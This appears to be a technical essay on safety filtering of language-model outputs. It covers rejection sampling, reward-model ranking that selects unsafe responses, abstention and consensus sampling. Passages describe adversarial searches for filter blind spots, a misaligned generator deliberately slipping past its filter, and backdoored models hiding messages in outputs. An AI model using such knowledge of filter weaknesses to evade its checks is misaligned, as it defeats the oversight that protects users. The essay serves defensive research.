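The filters rejected about a quarter of harmless completions and up to 30% of all random completions, including injurious ones. But when the system sampled until a completion passed, they rejected 50% to 60% of what the generator proposed. The filters and the generator were the same in both cases, and only how often each prompt appeared changed.

A test on random completions gives every prompt equal weight. Sampling until a completion passes gives more weight to prompts with low acceptance rates, because a prompt with acceptance rate a takes 1/a draws on average.

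Suppose that the filter accepts 90% of completions for four fifths of the prompts and 15% for the other fifth. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from Redwood's data. One random completion per prompt gives a rejection rate of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 25%. Now let the system sample until it has an accepted completion for each of 1,000 prompts:

- The 800 easy prompts take about 889 draws, of which 89 are rejections.
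- The 200 hard prompts take about 1,333 draws, of which 1,133 are rejections.
- Together that makes 2,222 draws and 1,222 rejections, or 55%.

The hard prompts are a fifth of the total but use 60% of the draws and account for 93% of the rejections. In general, the acceptance rate on random completions is the arithmetic mean of a over prompts, while the rate during sampling is the harmonic mean, 1 divided by the average of 1/a. The harmonic mean is never higher, and a few very small values of a can make it much lower. Many other mixtures of prompts would produce the same 25% and 55%, so Redwood's two averages do not determine how its hard prompts were distributed.

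The rejection rate during sampling also determines how much computing the system needs. At 50% to 60%, it needs 2 to 2.5 draws for each sentence it returns. A developer who estimated from the random test's 30% rejection rate would expect only 1.4.

### Hard prompts and false acceptances

Hard prompts also give the filter more chances to make a mistake. Ziegler told Filan that a prompt whose completions are mostly injurious might need about 20 draws, and that the system fails if the filter wrongly accepts even one injurious completion.

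Let f be the chance that one draw is both injurious and accepted. The system returns a random accepted draw, so the chance that the returned completion is injurious is f/a. If f is 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 1 in 90,000 for a prompt with a = 0.9, 1 in 15,000 for a = 0.15 and 1 in 2,000 for a = 0.02. f is probably also higher on violent prompts, which would widen the difference.

The injury rates in the table are adjusted for this. For each harmless test completion, Ziegler and colleagues drew 100 more completions of the same prompt, measured how many the filter accepted, and weighted the prompt by 1 divided by that share. For the basic filter, the correction was small. Dividing its two mistakes by the roughly 72,700 completions it accepted gives 0.0028%, against a weighted estimate of 0.0030%. With so few mistakes, the result depends heavily on which prompts produced them. The researchers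 warn that they may have missed a few failures on heavily weighted prompts, in which case the true rate could be well above their estimate.

Within one prompt, f/a does not depend on how many attempts the system may make. Sampling until acceptance therefore avoids the growing risk that Wachi and colleagues calculated for best-of-n, because it returns the first completion that passes rather than the highest-scoring one. A higher limit on attempts can still raise the overall injury rate, since the extra completions are for the hardest prompts, where f/a is highest.

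### From misses to delay

With no limit on attempts, sampling continues until a completion passes the filter. A prompt that would have had no passing completion in a short list now takes longer instead of failing, as the table shows.

| Acceptance rate | Average draws, no limit | Chance that 16 draws all fail | Chance that 100 draws all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
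| 0.15 | 6.7 | 7.4% | 1 in 11 million |
| 0.02 | 50 | 72% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 98% | 90% |

At an acceptance rate of 0.15, raising the limit from 16 attempts to 100 nearly eliminates empty results, and the system usually stops long before the limit. At 0.02, 100 attempts still fail for about one prompt in eight (0.98^100 = 0.133). The basic filter left only 0.08% of Redwood's prompts without a completion, so prompts with an acceptance rate of 0.02 or less must have been rare, probably no more than about 0.6% of the data.

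Other tasks have much lower acceptance rates. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, had a small Llama model write test scripts for a database program, and only 2 of 500 samples followed the required grammar. At that rate, a valid script takes 250 draws on average, and 100 draws all fail 67% of the time. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) tested samplers that avoid repeating earlier invalid outputs, which can reduce rejections. An older method of this kind still rejected over 99% of its samples in some cases after 1,000 draws, while the paper's own method reduced this to between 70% and 95% after 100. Redwood's system drew each sample independently of earlier rejections.

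The limit of 100 attempts also brings back the ceiling, here the ceiling for a list of 100 completions. Removing the limit leaves only the blind spots, where endless sampling is dangerous. Suppose every completion of a prompt describes an injury, and the filter accepts 0.08% of injurious completions, as the basic filter did on the test set. Within 100 attempts, the system has about an 8% chance of returning an injurious completion, and otherwise returns nothing. With no limit, it would eventually return one.

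When no completion passes, the generator may still have produced an acceptable one. Ziegler and colleagues list the prompts for which 100 attempts failed. Some make an injury hard to avoid, such as one that stops as electricity courses through a character's body. But the list also includes a potion recipe and an explanation of eye colour. The generator presumably wrote many harmless completions for these, and the filter rejected them all. If so, these failures belong to the selection gap.

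Ziegler and colleagues suggest training the generator against the filter if repeated sampling is too slow, as it can be for prompts where most completions fail. When it announced the project, Redwood Research proposed that ordinary reinforcement learning could raise the generator's reliability to 99.9%, and that the filter could share the generator's network, as LaMDA's did. Filtering might then add only about 0.1% to the computation. Nobody on the project had built such a system, and Redwood later said that it no longer fully stood by that part of the announcement.

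### What the reliability figures cover

Redwood had hoped for a system reliable to many decimal places, even against people trying to make it fail. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". Adversarial training had not measurably improved reliability on ordinary prompts, and he thought it had probably made little progress against some other attacks. Redwood also added a note to its announcement saying that the tone had been too positive for "somewhat weak results".

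The rate of 0.003% is an average that weights each kind of text by how often it occurs in ordinary stories, so it puts no useful limit on how badly the filter does on inputs that an adversary chooses. Suppose the filter always fails on some kind of injurious sentence that makes up one in a million ordinary completions. This adds 0.0001 percentage points to the ordinary failure rate, and a test of 100,000 completions would probably contain no examples of it. But someone who discovers that kind of sentence can fool the filter every time.

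By Redwood's figures, finding one failure of the basic filter by random sampling would take about 30,000 labelled completions and cost around $10,000. Contractors who searched deliberately, with software to help them, found one every 13 minutes, for about $8. Against the filter with the most adversarial training, they needed 26 minutes per failure. Most of the failures they found were indirect or borderline, but one of the researchers got a completion with an unmistakable death past a filter in about an hour.

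These searches tested the filter alone, since the contractors could write the completion as well as the prompt, including sentences that the generator would almost never produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this because they think a powerful, misaligned generator might one day deliberately try to get past its filter. In the system they built, an adversary who controlled only the prompt would have needed the generator to write the offending sentence and the filter to pass it. They did not measure how often such attacks would succeed.

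## Llama Guard with a reward model: when more candidates make the chosen answer less safe

Redwood's system returned the first completion that its filter accepted, without comparing it to other acceptable completions. Wachi and colleagues use a reward model to rank the candidates that pass the filter, a method they call constrained best-of-n. They use the term safety hacking for cases where the returned response passed the filter but is unsafe, which excludes abstentions.

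The paper separates two causes of unsafe chosen answers, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of accepted responses that are unsafe, and it depends on the generator and the filter. Amplification is the increase over that share caused by the ranking. If 2% of accepted responses are unsafe, picking one at random returns an unsafe response 2% of the time. If the top-ranked response is unsafe 10% of the time, the other 8 percentage points come from the ranking.

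### How a rare mistake comes to win

For any reward score t, let S be the chance that one draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let U be the same chance for an unsafe draw. The system is certain to return an unsafe response if the list contains an unsafe accepted candidate above t and no safe one. With n independent draws, the probability of this is

(1 − S)^n − (1 − S − U)^n.

The first term is the chance that no safe accepted candidate scores above t. The second removes the lists in which no accepted candidate of either kind does. Safety hacking can also happen in other ways, so this is a lower bound on its probability. For the upper bound, Wachi and colleagues start from the lists in which a safe accepted candidate scores above t and no unsafe one does. The system can't go wrong on these, so the probability of safety hacking is at most

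1 − (1 − U)^n + (1 − U − S)^n.

Both bounds hold for every t, so one can choose the t that makes each bound tightest.

Suppose that S is 0.1% and U is 1% at some score t. With 100 candidates, the lower bound is 57%. With 1,000 candidates it drops to 37%, because most lists that long contain a safe candidate above t. But if S is 0.01% and U is 0.5% at some higher t, the lower bound for 1,000 candidates is 90%.

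Such a t exists when the unsafe responses have the heavier upper tail, meaning their scores thin out more slowly towards the top of the scale. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain as n grows if t can rise with n so that n × S shrinks to zero while n × U grows without limit. Under that condition, making unsafe responses rarer only delays safety hacking to a larger n.

Even when a filter's average error is low, adding candidates can make the chosen answer less safe. Suppose a generator writes only two responses to some prompt, a safe one 99.9% of the time and an unsafe one 0.1% of the time. The filter accepts both, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. The system then returns the unsafe response whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 95% of the time with 3,000 candidates. The filter's root-mean-square error on a scale of 0 to 1 is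 only about 0.03, and the reward model's error can be arbitrarily small, because only the order of the two scores matters.

### A toy problem

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulation. Of the simulated responses, 39% are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe accepted responses have a true reward of 0.8, and the reward model scores them with a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The unsafe accepted responses have a true reward of only 0.2, but their error has a standard deviation of 1.0.

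With one candidate, 2.3% of the returned responses were unsafe, close to the contamination of 2.5%. With 8,192 candidates, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among the unsafe responses rises about five times as fast as the top score among the safe ones, and the size of each group affects its top score only through the logarithm. A list of 100 has about 39 safe accepted responses, whose best score is typically around 1.2, and one unsafe accepted response, which beats that score about 15% of the time. A list of 8,192 has about 3,200 safe accepted responses, whose best score is around 1.5, and about 82 unsafe accepted responses, around eight of which beat that score.

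A system that chose at random among the accepted responses stayed near 2.5% at every list length, so the long list alone did not cause the failure. When the researchers reduced the error on unsafe responses to 0.2, the same as for safe ones, safety hacking disappeared by n = 32. With an error of 0.6, it reached 70% at n = 8,192.

### The experiment with Llama Guard

In an experiment with real models, Wachi and colleagues collected harmful requests from three public sets and kept 714 for testing. They drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The filter was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, which accepted a response if its estimated probability of being safe was at least 95%. A reward model called Beaver ranked the accepted responses. A separate classifier from the HarmBench project was the reference judge, so safety hacking here means that Llama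 Guard accepted the returned response but HarmBench labelled it unsafe.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a different reward model, Skywork, keeping the same responses, filter decisions and HarmBench labels. They also tried Google's ShieldGemma as the filter. The table gives percentages of the cases in which the system returned a response.

| Filter | Ranking model | n | Every accepted candidate unsafe | Unsafe candidate outranked safe ones | Total safety hacking |
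|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Beaver | 1 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Llama Guard | Beaver | 256 | 1.6 | 11.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama Guard | Skywork | 256 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 1 | 12.1 | 0 | 12.1 |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 256 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 14.8 |

(Some totals differ from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

More candidates made the returned response less safe when Beaver ranked them, but safer when Skywork did. Only the ranking differed between the two, so we cannot predict from the filter's error rate whether more candidates will make a system's responses more or less safe. Among the responses that Llama Guard accepted, Beaver gave more of its highest scores to unsafe ones, while Skywork gave more of them to safe ones.

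As n grew, Beaver's scores for the returned responses kept rising, but ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which penalized unsafe and unresponsive answers, got worse. A developer who monitored only Beaver's scores would have missed the decline.

The Skywork result may not hold for longer lists of candidates. Its safe responses had the heavier tail over the range that 256 draws could show, but rarer responses might behave differently.

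### Empty lists, misses and selection errors

The two middle columns of the table separate failures that a better ranking could have prevented from those it could not. In 1.6% of cases at n = 256, Llama Guard accepted some candidates but no safe ones, so no reranker confined to the accepted candidates could have returned a safe response. All the other failures were selection errors. Going from one candidate to 256 removed most of the failures in which no safe candidate was accepted, as the miss-rate formula would suggest, but with Beaver the new selection errors outweighed that gain.

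The 1.6% is not quite a miss rate for the full candidate list, because some of those lists may have contained safe responses that Llama Guard rejected. In those cases, the filter caused the failure. Labelling errors could instead lower the figure, since a prompt drops out of this column if HarmBench mislabels even one unsafe response as safe.

These percentages also leave out abstentions. Wachi and colleagues report abstention rates for ShieldGemma but not for Llama Guard. Llama Guard accepted 83% of responses to a separate set of 179 prompts, which suggests that a system using it would abstain about 17% of the time with one candidate. Using ShieldGemma, the system abstained 14.2% of the time with one candidate and 1.3% of the time with 256.

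From the ShieldGemma figures, one can work out what happened to each of the 714 prompts at n = 256:

| Accepted candidates | Prompts | Unsafe response returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Only safe ones | 421 | 0 |
| Both safe and unsafe ones | 277 | 97 |
| Only unsafe ones | 7 | 7 |

A perfect judge choosing among the accepted candidates would have failed on 7 prompts, and Beaver failed on 104. On the 277 mixed lists, Beaver's top choice was safe only 65% of the time.

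All 256 candidates failed the filter on nine prompts. That is far more prompts than we would expect if each had the average rejection rate of 14%, so the prompts clearly differ in difficulty, as they did in the earlier cases.

Abstentions also affect the comparison between short and long lists. As a share of all prompts, including those with no answer, safety hacking with ShieldGemma rose from roughly 10% with the short list to 14.6% with the long one, a larger increase than the table shows. The longer list turned many abstentions into answers, some of them unsafe.

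A plain refusal counts as safe in this experiment, so the figures say little about useful answers to borderline questions.

### Limiting how far the choice departs from a random one

As a remedy, Wachi and colleagues propose keeping the ranking from concentrating too heavily on a few responses. For each response, let w be the probability that the system returns it, divided by the probability that a random accepted draw would produce it. The concentration, C, is the average of w² over random accepted draws. A random choice gives C = 1, as does Redwood's sampler. Always taking the top-ranked of k accepted candidates gives C = k²/(2k − 1), or roughly k/2, if there are no ties.

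If the contamination is κ, the probability of returning an unsafe response differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)).

With κ = 9% and C = 1.1, the system returns an unsafe response at most 18% of the time. With C = 2, the limit is 38%, and with C = 50 the formula gives no useful limit. The limit depends on n only through C, so a method that keeps C low gets the same guarantee for any number of candidates.

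Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates and discard those that fail the filter.
2. Clip the reward scores to a fixed range, so that no extreme score can dominate.
3. Give each remaining candidate the weight (r − λ)/β, where r is its clipped score, or zero if that is negative. Choose λ so that the weights average 1.
4. Pick one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

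The setting β controls how cautious the selection is. Suppose four candidates have passed the filter, with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table shows each one's chance of being selected.

| β | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 8% | 33% | 58% |
| 4 | 16% | 22% | 28% | 34% |

Selection matches best-of-n when β is small and approaches a random choice when β is large. In the toy problem with β = 1, between 1.5% and 2.4% of the returned responses were unsafe at every list length, and the average true reward stayed near 0.79. With β = 0.02, 15% of the returned responses were unsafe at n = 8,192.

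Constrained pessimistic sampling limits amplification but doesn't reduce contamination. It can't identify which accepted responses are unsafe, and it still favours unsafe ones that have high scores. It can also do worse than ordinary ranking when the reward model happens to rank safe responses higher. With Skywork at n = 256, it returned an unsafe response 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-n.

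### Is best-of-n optimal?

Constrained pessimistic sampling adapts an idea from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025; a different Huang from the parsing researcher). They ask how close any selection method can get to an ideal one when its reward model is imperfect and there is no safety filter.

The answer depends partly on coverage, which measures how much more likely the ideal method is than the generator to give the responses that the ideal method returns. If the ideal method returns only acceptable responses, in the same proportions as the generator, the coverage number is 1/p. For a prompt with p = 2%, that is 50. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary responses. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there are cases in which it falls short of the ideal by at least

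¼ × √(coverage × ε²).

With a coverage number of 50 and an error of 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, the shortfall is about 0.018, and more computation can't remove it.

With a well-chosen n, best-of-n can match the best achievable result if the ideal method is never more than a fixed number of times as likely as the generator to give any particular response. If that ratio is limited only on average, best-of-n can fall short. In both cases, its performance gets worse once n passes a critical point. The paper's method penalizes concentration in much the same way as constrained pessimistic sampling. The paper proves that this method is optimal in this setting and doesn't get worse as n grows.

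Sriraman and Block judge best-of-n more favourably, although Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. They argue that average true reward is often the wrong target. Most reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of responses, so there may be no true score for them to approximate. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response best-of-n picks. They instead measure success by win rate, how often people or another judge would prefer the returned response to an ordinary one. On that measure, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and that the earlier paper's method can be arbitrarily worse than their own alternative.

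The two results are compatible because they concern different goals. They agree when the reward is either 0 or 1, because average reward and win rate are then equivalent. Both also show that too large an n does harm.

A high win rate is weak evidence of safety. One dangerous response in a thousand lowers it by at most 0.1 percentage points, the same as one dull response in a thousand. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier proof relied on rare responses with extreme rewards, which barely affect win rate. A safety filter is largely meant to handle rare, extreme responses, so the earlier paper's measure seems the better fit here.

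Sriraman and Block's alternative draws n candidates, keeps the top fraction 1/M by reward score, and returns one of those at random. With 256 candidates and M = 16, it picks from the top 16. Adding candidates no longer makes the selection more extreme because the fraction stays fixed, though a developer still has to choose M.

Choosing n or M well requires some true labels. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They argue that as selection pressure increases, true quality typically either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. To look for it, their tuning procedure uses responses that have both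 reward scores and true scores. Safety labels are expensive, and the best n for one kind of request may be wrong for another.

*From Curiosity to Caution* makes the penalty specific to each response, on the grounds that a limit on overall concentration also holds back good but unusual responses. The method trains a small network to predict some of the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses. A large prediction error marks a response as unusual, and the system subtracts a multiple of that error from the response's reward. On school maths problems, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On a harder set of reasoning tasks that the network had not seen in training, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty, compared with 17.3% to 1.7% without it.

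This approach should help against false acceptances that are unusual inputs for the reward model, but it would do little about a fluent, ordinary-looking answer with one dangerous detail, such as advice to add lemon juice to bleach.

### Different rules for the same 16 responses

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) tested whether the decision rule matters when the candidates and their Llama Guard scores stay the same. The test used 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, each with 16 responses from various language models. Humans had labeled each response as compliance or refusal.

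Their own rule starts from a safe stock answer. For each candidate i, it computes the extra helpfulness Mᵢ and the extra risk Δᵢ relative to that answer. It then assigns each candidate a probability πᵢ so as to

maximize Σ πᵢMᵢ, subject to Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T,

where T is a risk budget. A standard solver for linear programs finds the probabilities, and the system draws one response accordingly.

This rule limits the average risk of the mixture, whereas an ordinary filter checks each candidate separately. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the only candidate besides the stock answer has an extra risk of 0.4. A filter with a cutoff of 0.1 would reject the candidate. The linear program returns it 25% of the time and the stock answer 75% of the time. This keeps the average extra risk within the budget, but a user who gets the candidate still faces the full extra risk of 0.4.

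The table shows how often each rule chose a response that people had labelled as a refusal. A language model rated the quality of those refusals from 1 (a flat no) to 3 (an informative answer with a safe alternative).

| Rule | Safe choices out of 440 | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Llama Guard safety score | 436 | 1.99 |
| Filter at 50% risk, then most helpful | 284 | 2.02 |
| Linear program, T = −2 | 419 | 2.11 |
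| Linear program, T = −10 | 436 | 1.98 |

(T can be negative because the risk scores are on a logarithmic scale.)

One rule found a safe response for 436 of the 440 requests, so at most 4 of the lists (0.9%) lacked one. Nearly all the failures were therefore selection errors. Filtering and then ranking by helpfulness, which is constrained best-of-n with a different ranking score, did worst. For an unsafe request, the most helpful-looking response that passes the filter is often one that complies.

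Nguyen and Tran-Thanh conclude that the linear program finds 81 more safe responses than the best possible filter cutoff. They compare its 419 with 338 for the strictest cutoff they tried, but their table lists 392 for that cutoff, which would reduce the advantage to 27. The 392 is probably right, since it matches the unsafe rate listed beside it. For several other rules, the listed rates and counts don't match. For example, the rule that chose only 4 unsafe responses has a listed unsafe rate of 15.7%. Simply picking the safest candidate gave more safe choices than the linear program, so the case for the program rests mainly on its slightly better refusals.

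### Subtracting a price for harm

A system can also put safety into the ranking score itself. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, rank candidates by

r − λc,

where r is a helpfulness score, c is a harm score from a separate cost model, and λ is the price of harm. Suppose a harmful response has r = 5 and c = 4, and a safe one has r = 3 and c = −1. With λ = 0, the harmful response wins by 5 to 3. With λ = 0.6, the safe one wins by 3.6 to 2.6.

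Developers often set the penalty on harm, λ, by hand. Chittepu and colleagues derive it from a limit on average harm. They sample several responses to each prompt in a small set and estimate the average harm that would remain at different values of λ. Average harm never increases as λ rises, so a binary search can find the lowest value that meets the limit. For one small Llama model, this gave λ = 0.6. In their best-of-n tests, average harm exceeded the limit at lower values, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

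The measured benefit of penalizing harm depended on the judge. When reward and cost models from the Beaver family scored the responses, best-of-n without a penalty gave very harmful ones, and the calibrated penalty offered the best balance of any method that left the generator unchanged. When GPT-4o mini scored them, the penalty made hardly any difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o mini's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. That is plausible, but the Beaver models are also closer to the scores used for ranking, which may have made the method look better.

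Wachi and colleagues may have gotten these results because their ranking model scored helpfulness but not harm. Their Beaver model comes from Safe RLHF, a method that trains separate models for the two, and they used only the helpfulness model. On a harmful request, such a model may well give its highest scores to responses that comply. Subtracting a harm score from the helpfulness score could reduce that advantage.

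Unlike a filter, a penalty on harm never rules a response out, and a limit on average harm can be met even when a rare response is very harmful. If 99 responses have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. The penalty also helps only if the cost model detects the harmful responses that the filter missed, and two models trained on similar examples may well miss the same ones.

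## What to return when no candidate passes: abstention, fallback and calibrated sampling

When no candidate is acceptable, most systems can refuse, ask a person to step in, or fall back on another model or an earlier version.

### What abstention can and can't achieve

Over many prompts, let A be the share for which a system returns an acceptable response, U the share for which it returns an unacceptable one, and D the share for which it abstains. The three add up to 1. If the miss rate is m, then

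A ≤ 1 − m, and therefore U + D ≥ m.

The first inequality is the ceiling. The second holds because, when the list has no acceptable response, the system can only abstain or return something unacceptable. Like the stock refusal discussed earlier, abstaining every time reduces U to zero but can't raise A.

In the two-group example, 16 candidates per prompt gave a miss rate of 8.5%. A system that abstains on 3% of all prompts must therefore return an unacceptable response on at least another 5.5%. A perfect judge would abstain on exactly 8.5%. A real filter strict enough to prevent every false acceptance would abstain more often, because it would also reject some acceptable candidates.

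Whether to abstain on a given prompt depends on how much harm a bad answer does. Suppose an acceptable response has value 1, an unacceptable one has value −L, and abstaining has value 0. A response with probability c of being acceptable then has expected value c − L(1 − c), which is positive only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). If a bad answer does 20 times as much harm as a good answer does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 95% sure. Abstaining loses nothing on a plainly malicious request, because a refusal is the acceptable response.

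### A reward score with a meaningful zero

This rule needs a score that shows whether a response is good enough, and scores learned from comparisons don't provide one, as the case of Anthropic's harmlessness model showed. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* solves the problem by changing the training data. People who compare responses may also reject all of them, and the reward model treats this "outside option" as one more choice, with a fixed score of 0. For responses with scores r₁, …, r_J, the model's probability that a person picks response i is

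e^(rᵢ) / (1 + e^(r₁) + … + e^(r_J)),

where the 1 represents the outside option. Adding 5 to every response's score now changes the probabilities, because the score for rejection stays at 0. A positive score means that people would choose the response over rejection more often than not.

As mentioned earlier, the paper raises the cutoff as the list grows. To calculate it, let F(t) be the share of responses to hard prompts that score t or lower. The cutoff τ for n candidates is the solution of

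F(τ)^n = F(0).

With this cutoff, the best of n responses to a hard prompt passes as often as a single response would pass a cutoff of 0. If 95% of responses to hard prompts score below 0, the cutoff for 16 candidates is the 99.7th percentile of scores for responses to hard prompts.

In the paper's experiment, a small language model continued negative film reviews, and a continuation counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it positive. With ordinary best-of-n, the number of unacceptable winners that scored above 0 rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. Drawing two batches of 16 and applying the raised cutoffs reduced that number to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. A safety filter might benefit less, because sentiment is much easier to judge than safety and the human comparisons of responses were simulated.

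### SAFER: choosing the number of samples, then the filter

A higher cutoff doesn't help if the list is too short to contain a good answer. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) uses labelled examples to choose both the number of samples and the filter's cutoff. Each question has a reference answer, and a sampled answer is admissible if it matches the reference closely enough. The developer sets a maximum number of samples, M, and an acceptable risk for each stage, α for sampling and β for filtering.

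The first stage sets the number of samples:

1. Draw M answers to each question in a calibration set, and label each answer as admissible or not.
2. For every s from 1 to M, find the share of questions with no admissible answer among the first s. This is the miss rate for lists of length s.
3. Replace each share with an upper confidence limit, the highest true miss rate that would still produce so few misses at least 5% of the time. (Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson method.)
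4. Choose the smallest s whose limit is at most α. If even M samples are not enough, abstain.

The confidence limit allows for a calibration set that is easier than average by chance. If 40 of 1,000 questions have no admissible answer, the observed miss rate is 4%, but the limit is about 5.2%, which is too high for a target of 5%. With 30 misses the limit is about 4%. The gap between the limit and the observed rate is wider for small calibration sets, so 4 misses in 100 questions give a limit of 8.9%.

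In step 4, SAFER abstains on the whole task if the generator can't meet the target within M samples. It can't abstain only on the new questions that lack an admissible answer, because identifying them would require reference answers.

The second stage sets the filter by conformal risk control, a general way to choose a threshold from labelled examples without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed:

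1. Keep only the calibration questions that have an admissible answer among their first s samples.
2. Give each answer an uncertainty score by adding up −log(probability) over its word fragments, so that improbable answers score high.
3. For each possible cutoff, discard the answers that score above it, and count the questions that lose all their admissible answers.
4. Choose the strictest cutoff for which (losses + 1)/(questions + 1) is at most β.

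As a precaution, the extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen question as a loss. With 960 questions and β = 10%, the filter may lose at most 95 of them.

The filtering guarantee assumes that an admissible answer is already in the list. If one is there, the filter removes all the admissible answers with probability at most β. If there is none, the filtered list can't contain one either, as Wang and colleagues point out. Sampling succeeds with probability at least 1 − α, and filtering then succeeds with probability at least 1 − β, so the chance of ending up without an admissible answer is at most

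1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ.

For α = 5% and β = 10%, that is 14.5%.

According to the paper, this combined limit holds for at least 95% of calibration sets. The proof supports that for sampling, but for filtering it only limits the average failure rate across calibration sets, so more than 5% of sets could exceed the combined limit.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters failed on 12.5% to 13.8% of the test questions, below the limit of 14.5%. With β = 5%, the limit was 9.75%, and one model's failure rate averaged 8.9% with a spread of 1.3 points, so some individual runs probably exceeded it. An earlier method, TRON, assumed that enough sampling would always produce a correct answer. It did worse at the sampling stage, where its miss rate for one model was above 6% against a target of 3%.

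On CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage, one Qwen model's miss rate (the share of questions with no admissible answer among its samples) fell from 37.2% with one sample to about 22.3% with 19, then levelled off. A developer who wanted a miss rate of 20% would have had to abstain from the whole task or find a better generator. A larger Qwen model had fewer misses at every number of samples. Some of the remaining misses may be labelling errors, since whether an answer matched the reference depended on a sentence-similarity score.

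The first stage of SAFER would be a good way to choose n for a safety filter with a target miss rate. It would need up to 20,000 labels for 1,000 prompts with 20 responses each. Its guarantee also holds only if new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, but attackers deliberately send unusual ones.

The second stage is less suitable because it limits how often the filter removes every good answer, not how often it keeps a bad one. SAFER returns all the answers that pass the filter, an average of 5.5 out of 7.9 for a Llama model on TriviaQA with β = 10%, so a list of one safe answer and four dangerous ones would count as a success. A developer would still need a separate limit on false acceptances and a way to pick one answer.

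### Consensus sampling: returning what several models would have produced

Some unsafe outputs look harmless to any filter that inspects their content, such as an image that carries a hidden message or a program with a planted security hole. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a test that ignores the content and compares the probabilities that several models give to the same output. The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which.

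1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this response.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If it is rejected, start again. After R rounds without an accepted response, abstain.

Suppose s = 2 and three models assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 to a response. The two lowest values average 0.1 and all three average 0.367, so the system accepts the response with probability 0.1/0.367, or about 0.27. The system would always accept the response if all three models gave it 0.1, and would never accept it if two of them gave it 0. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but the acceptance probability depends only on the ratio of the two averages.

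The safety guarantee follows from what can happen in one round. The chance of drawing a particular response is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s lowest, which is 0.1 in the example. That can't be more than the average over the safe models, whatever the other models do. Adding up over all unsafe responses and all R rounds gives

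P(unsafe response) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

If two models each produce an unsafe response once in 10,000 draws and R = 10, the system returns an unsafe response at most once in 1,000 prompts, even if the third model is always unsafe. Choosing one of the three models at random would return an unsafe response about a third of the time. The inequality holds for any set of responses, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

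How often the system abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible responses, of the lower of their two probabilities. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models with no responses in common have an overlap of 0. With three models, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2 between the two safe ones, each round returns a response at least 10% of the time, so the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or 35% for R = 10. Reducing this limit to 1% takes 44 rounds, which also makes the limit on risk 44 times the safe models' average.

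Low overlap is a serious obstacle for chat models. Two safe models may give the same advice about bleach in different words, and Kalai and colleagues warn that overlap can shrink exponentially with output length. They expect the method to work better for short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.

The guarantee also helps little when fewer than s models are safe on a prompt. If one of the two safest models is unsafe half the time, their average risk is at least 25%, and with four rounds the limit on risk reaches 100%. Kalai and colleagues therefore think the method is better at stopping backdoors than jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, while a jailbreak often works on many. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so the risk accumulates over repeated requests.

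A test of the method used 30 image prompts and three sources. Two were ordinary copies of one image model, and the third used the same model to hide a fictitious credit card number in each picture. The system never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

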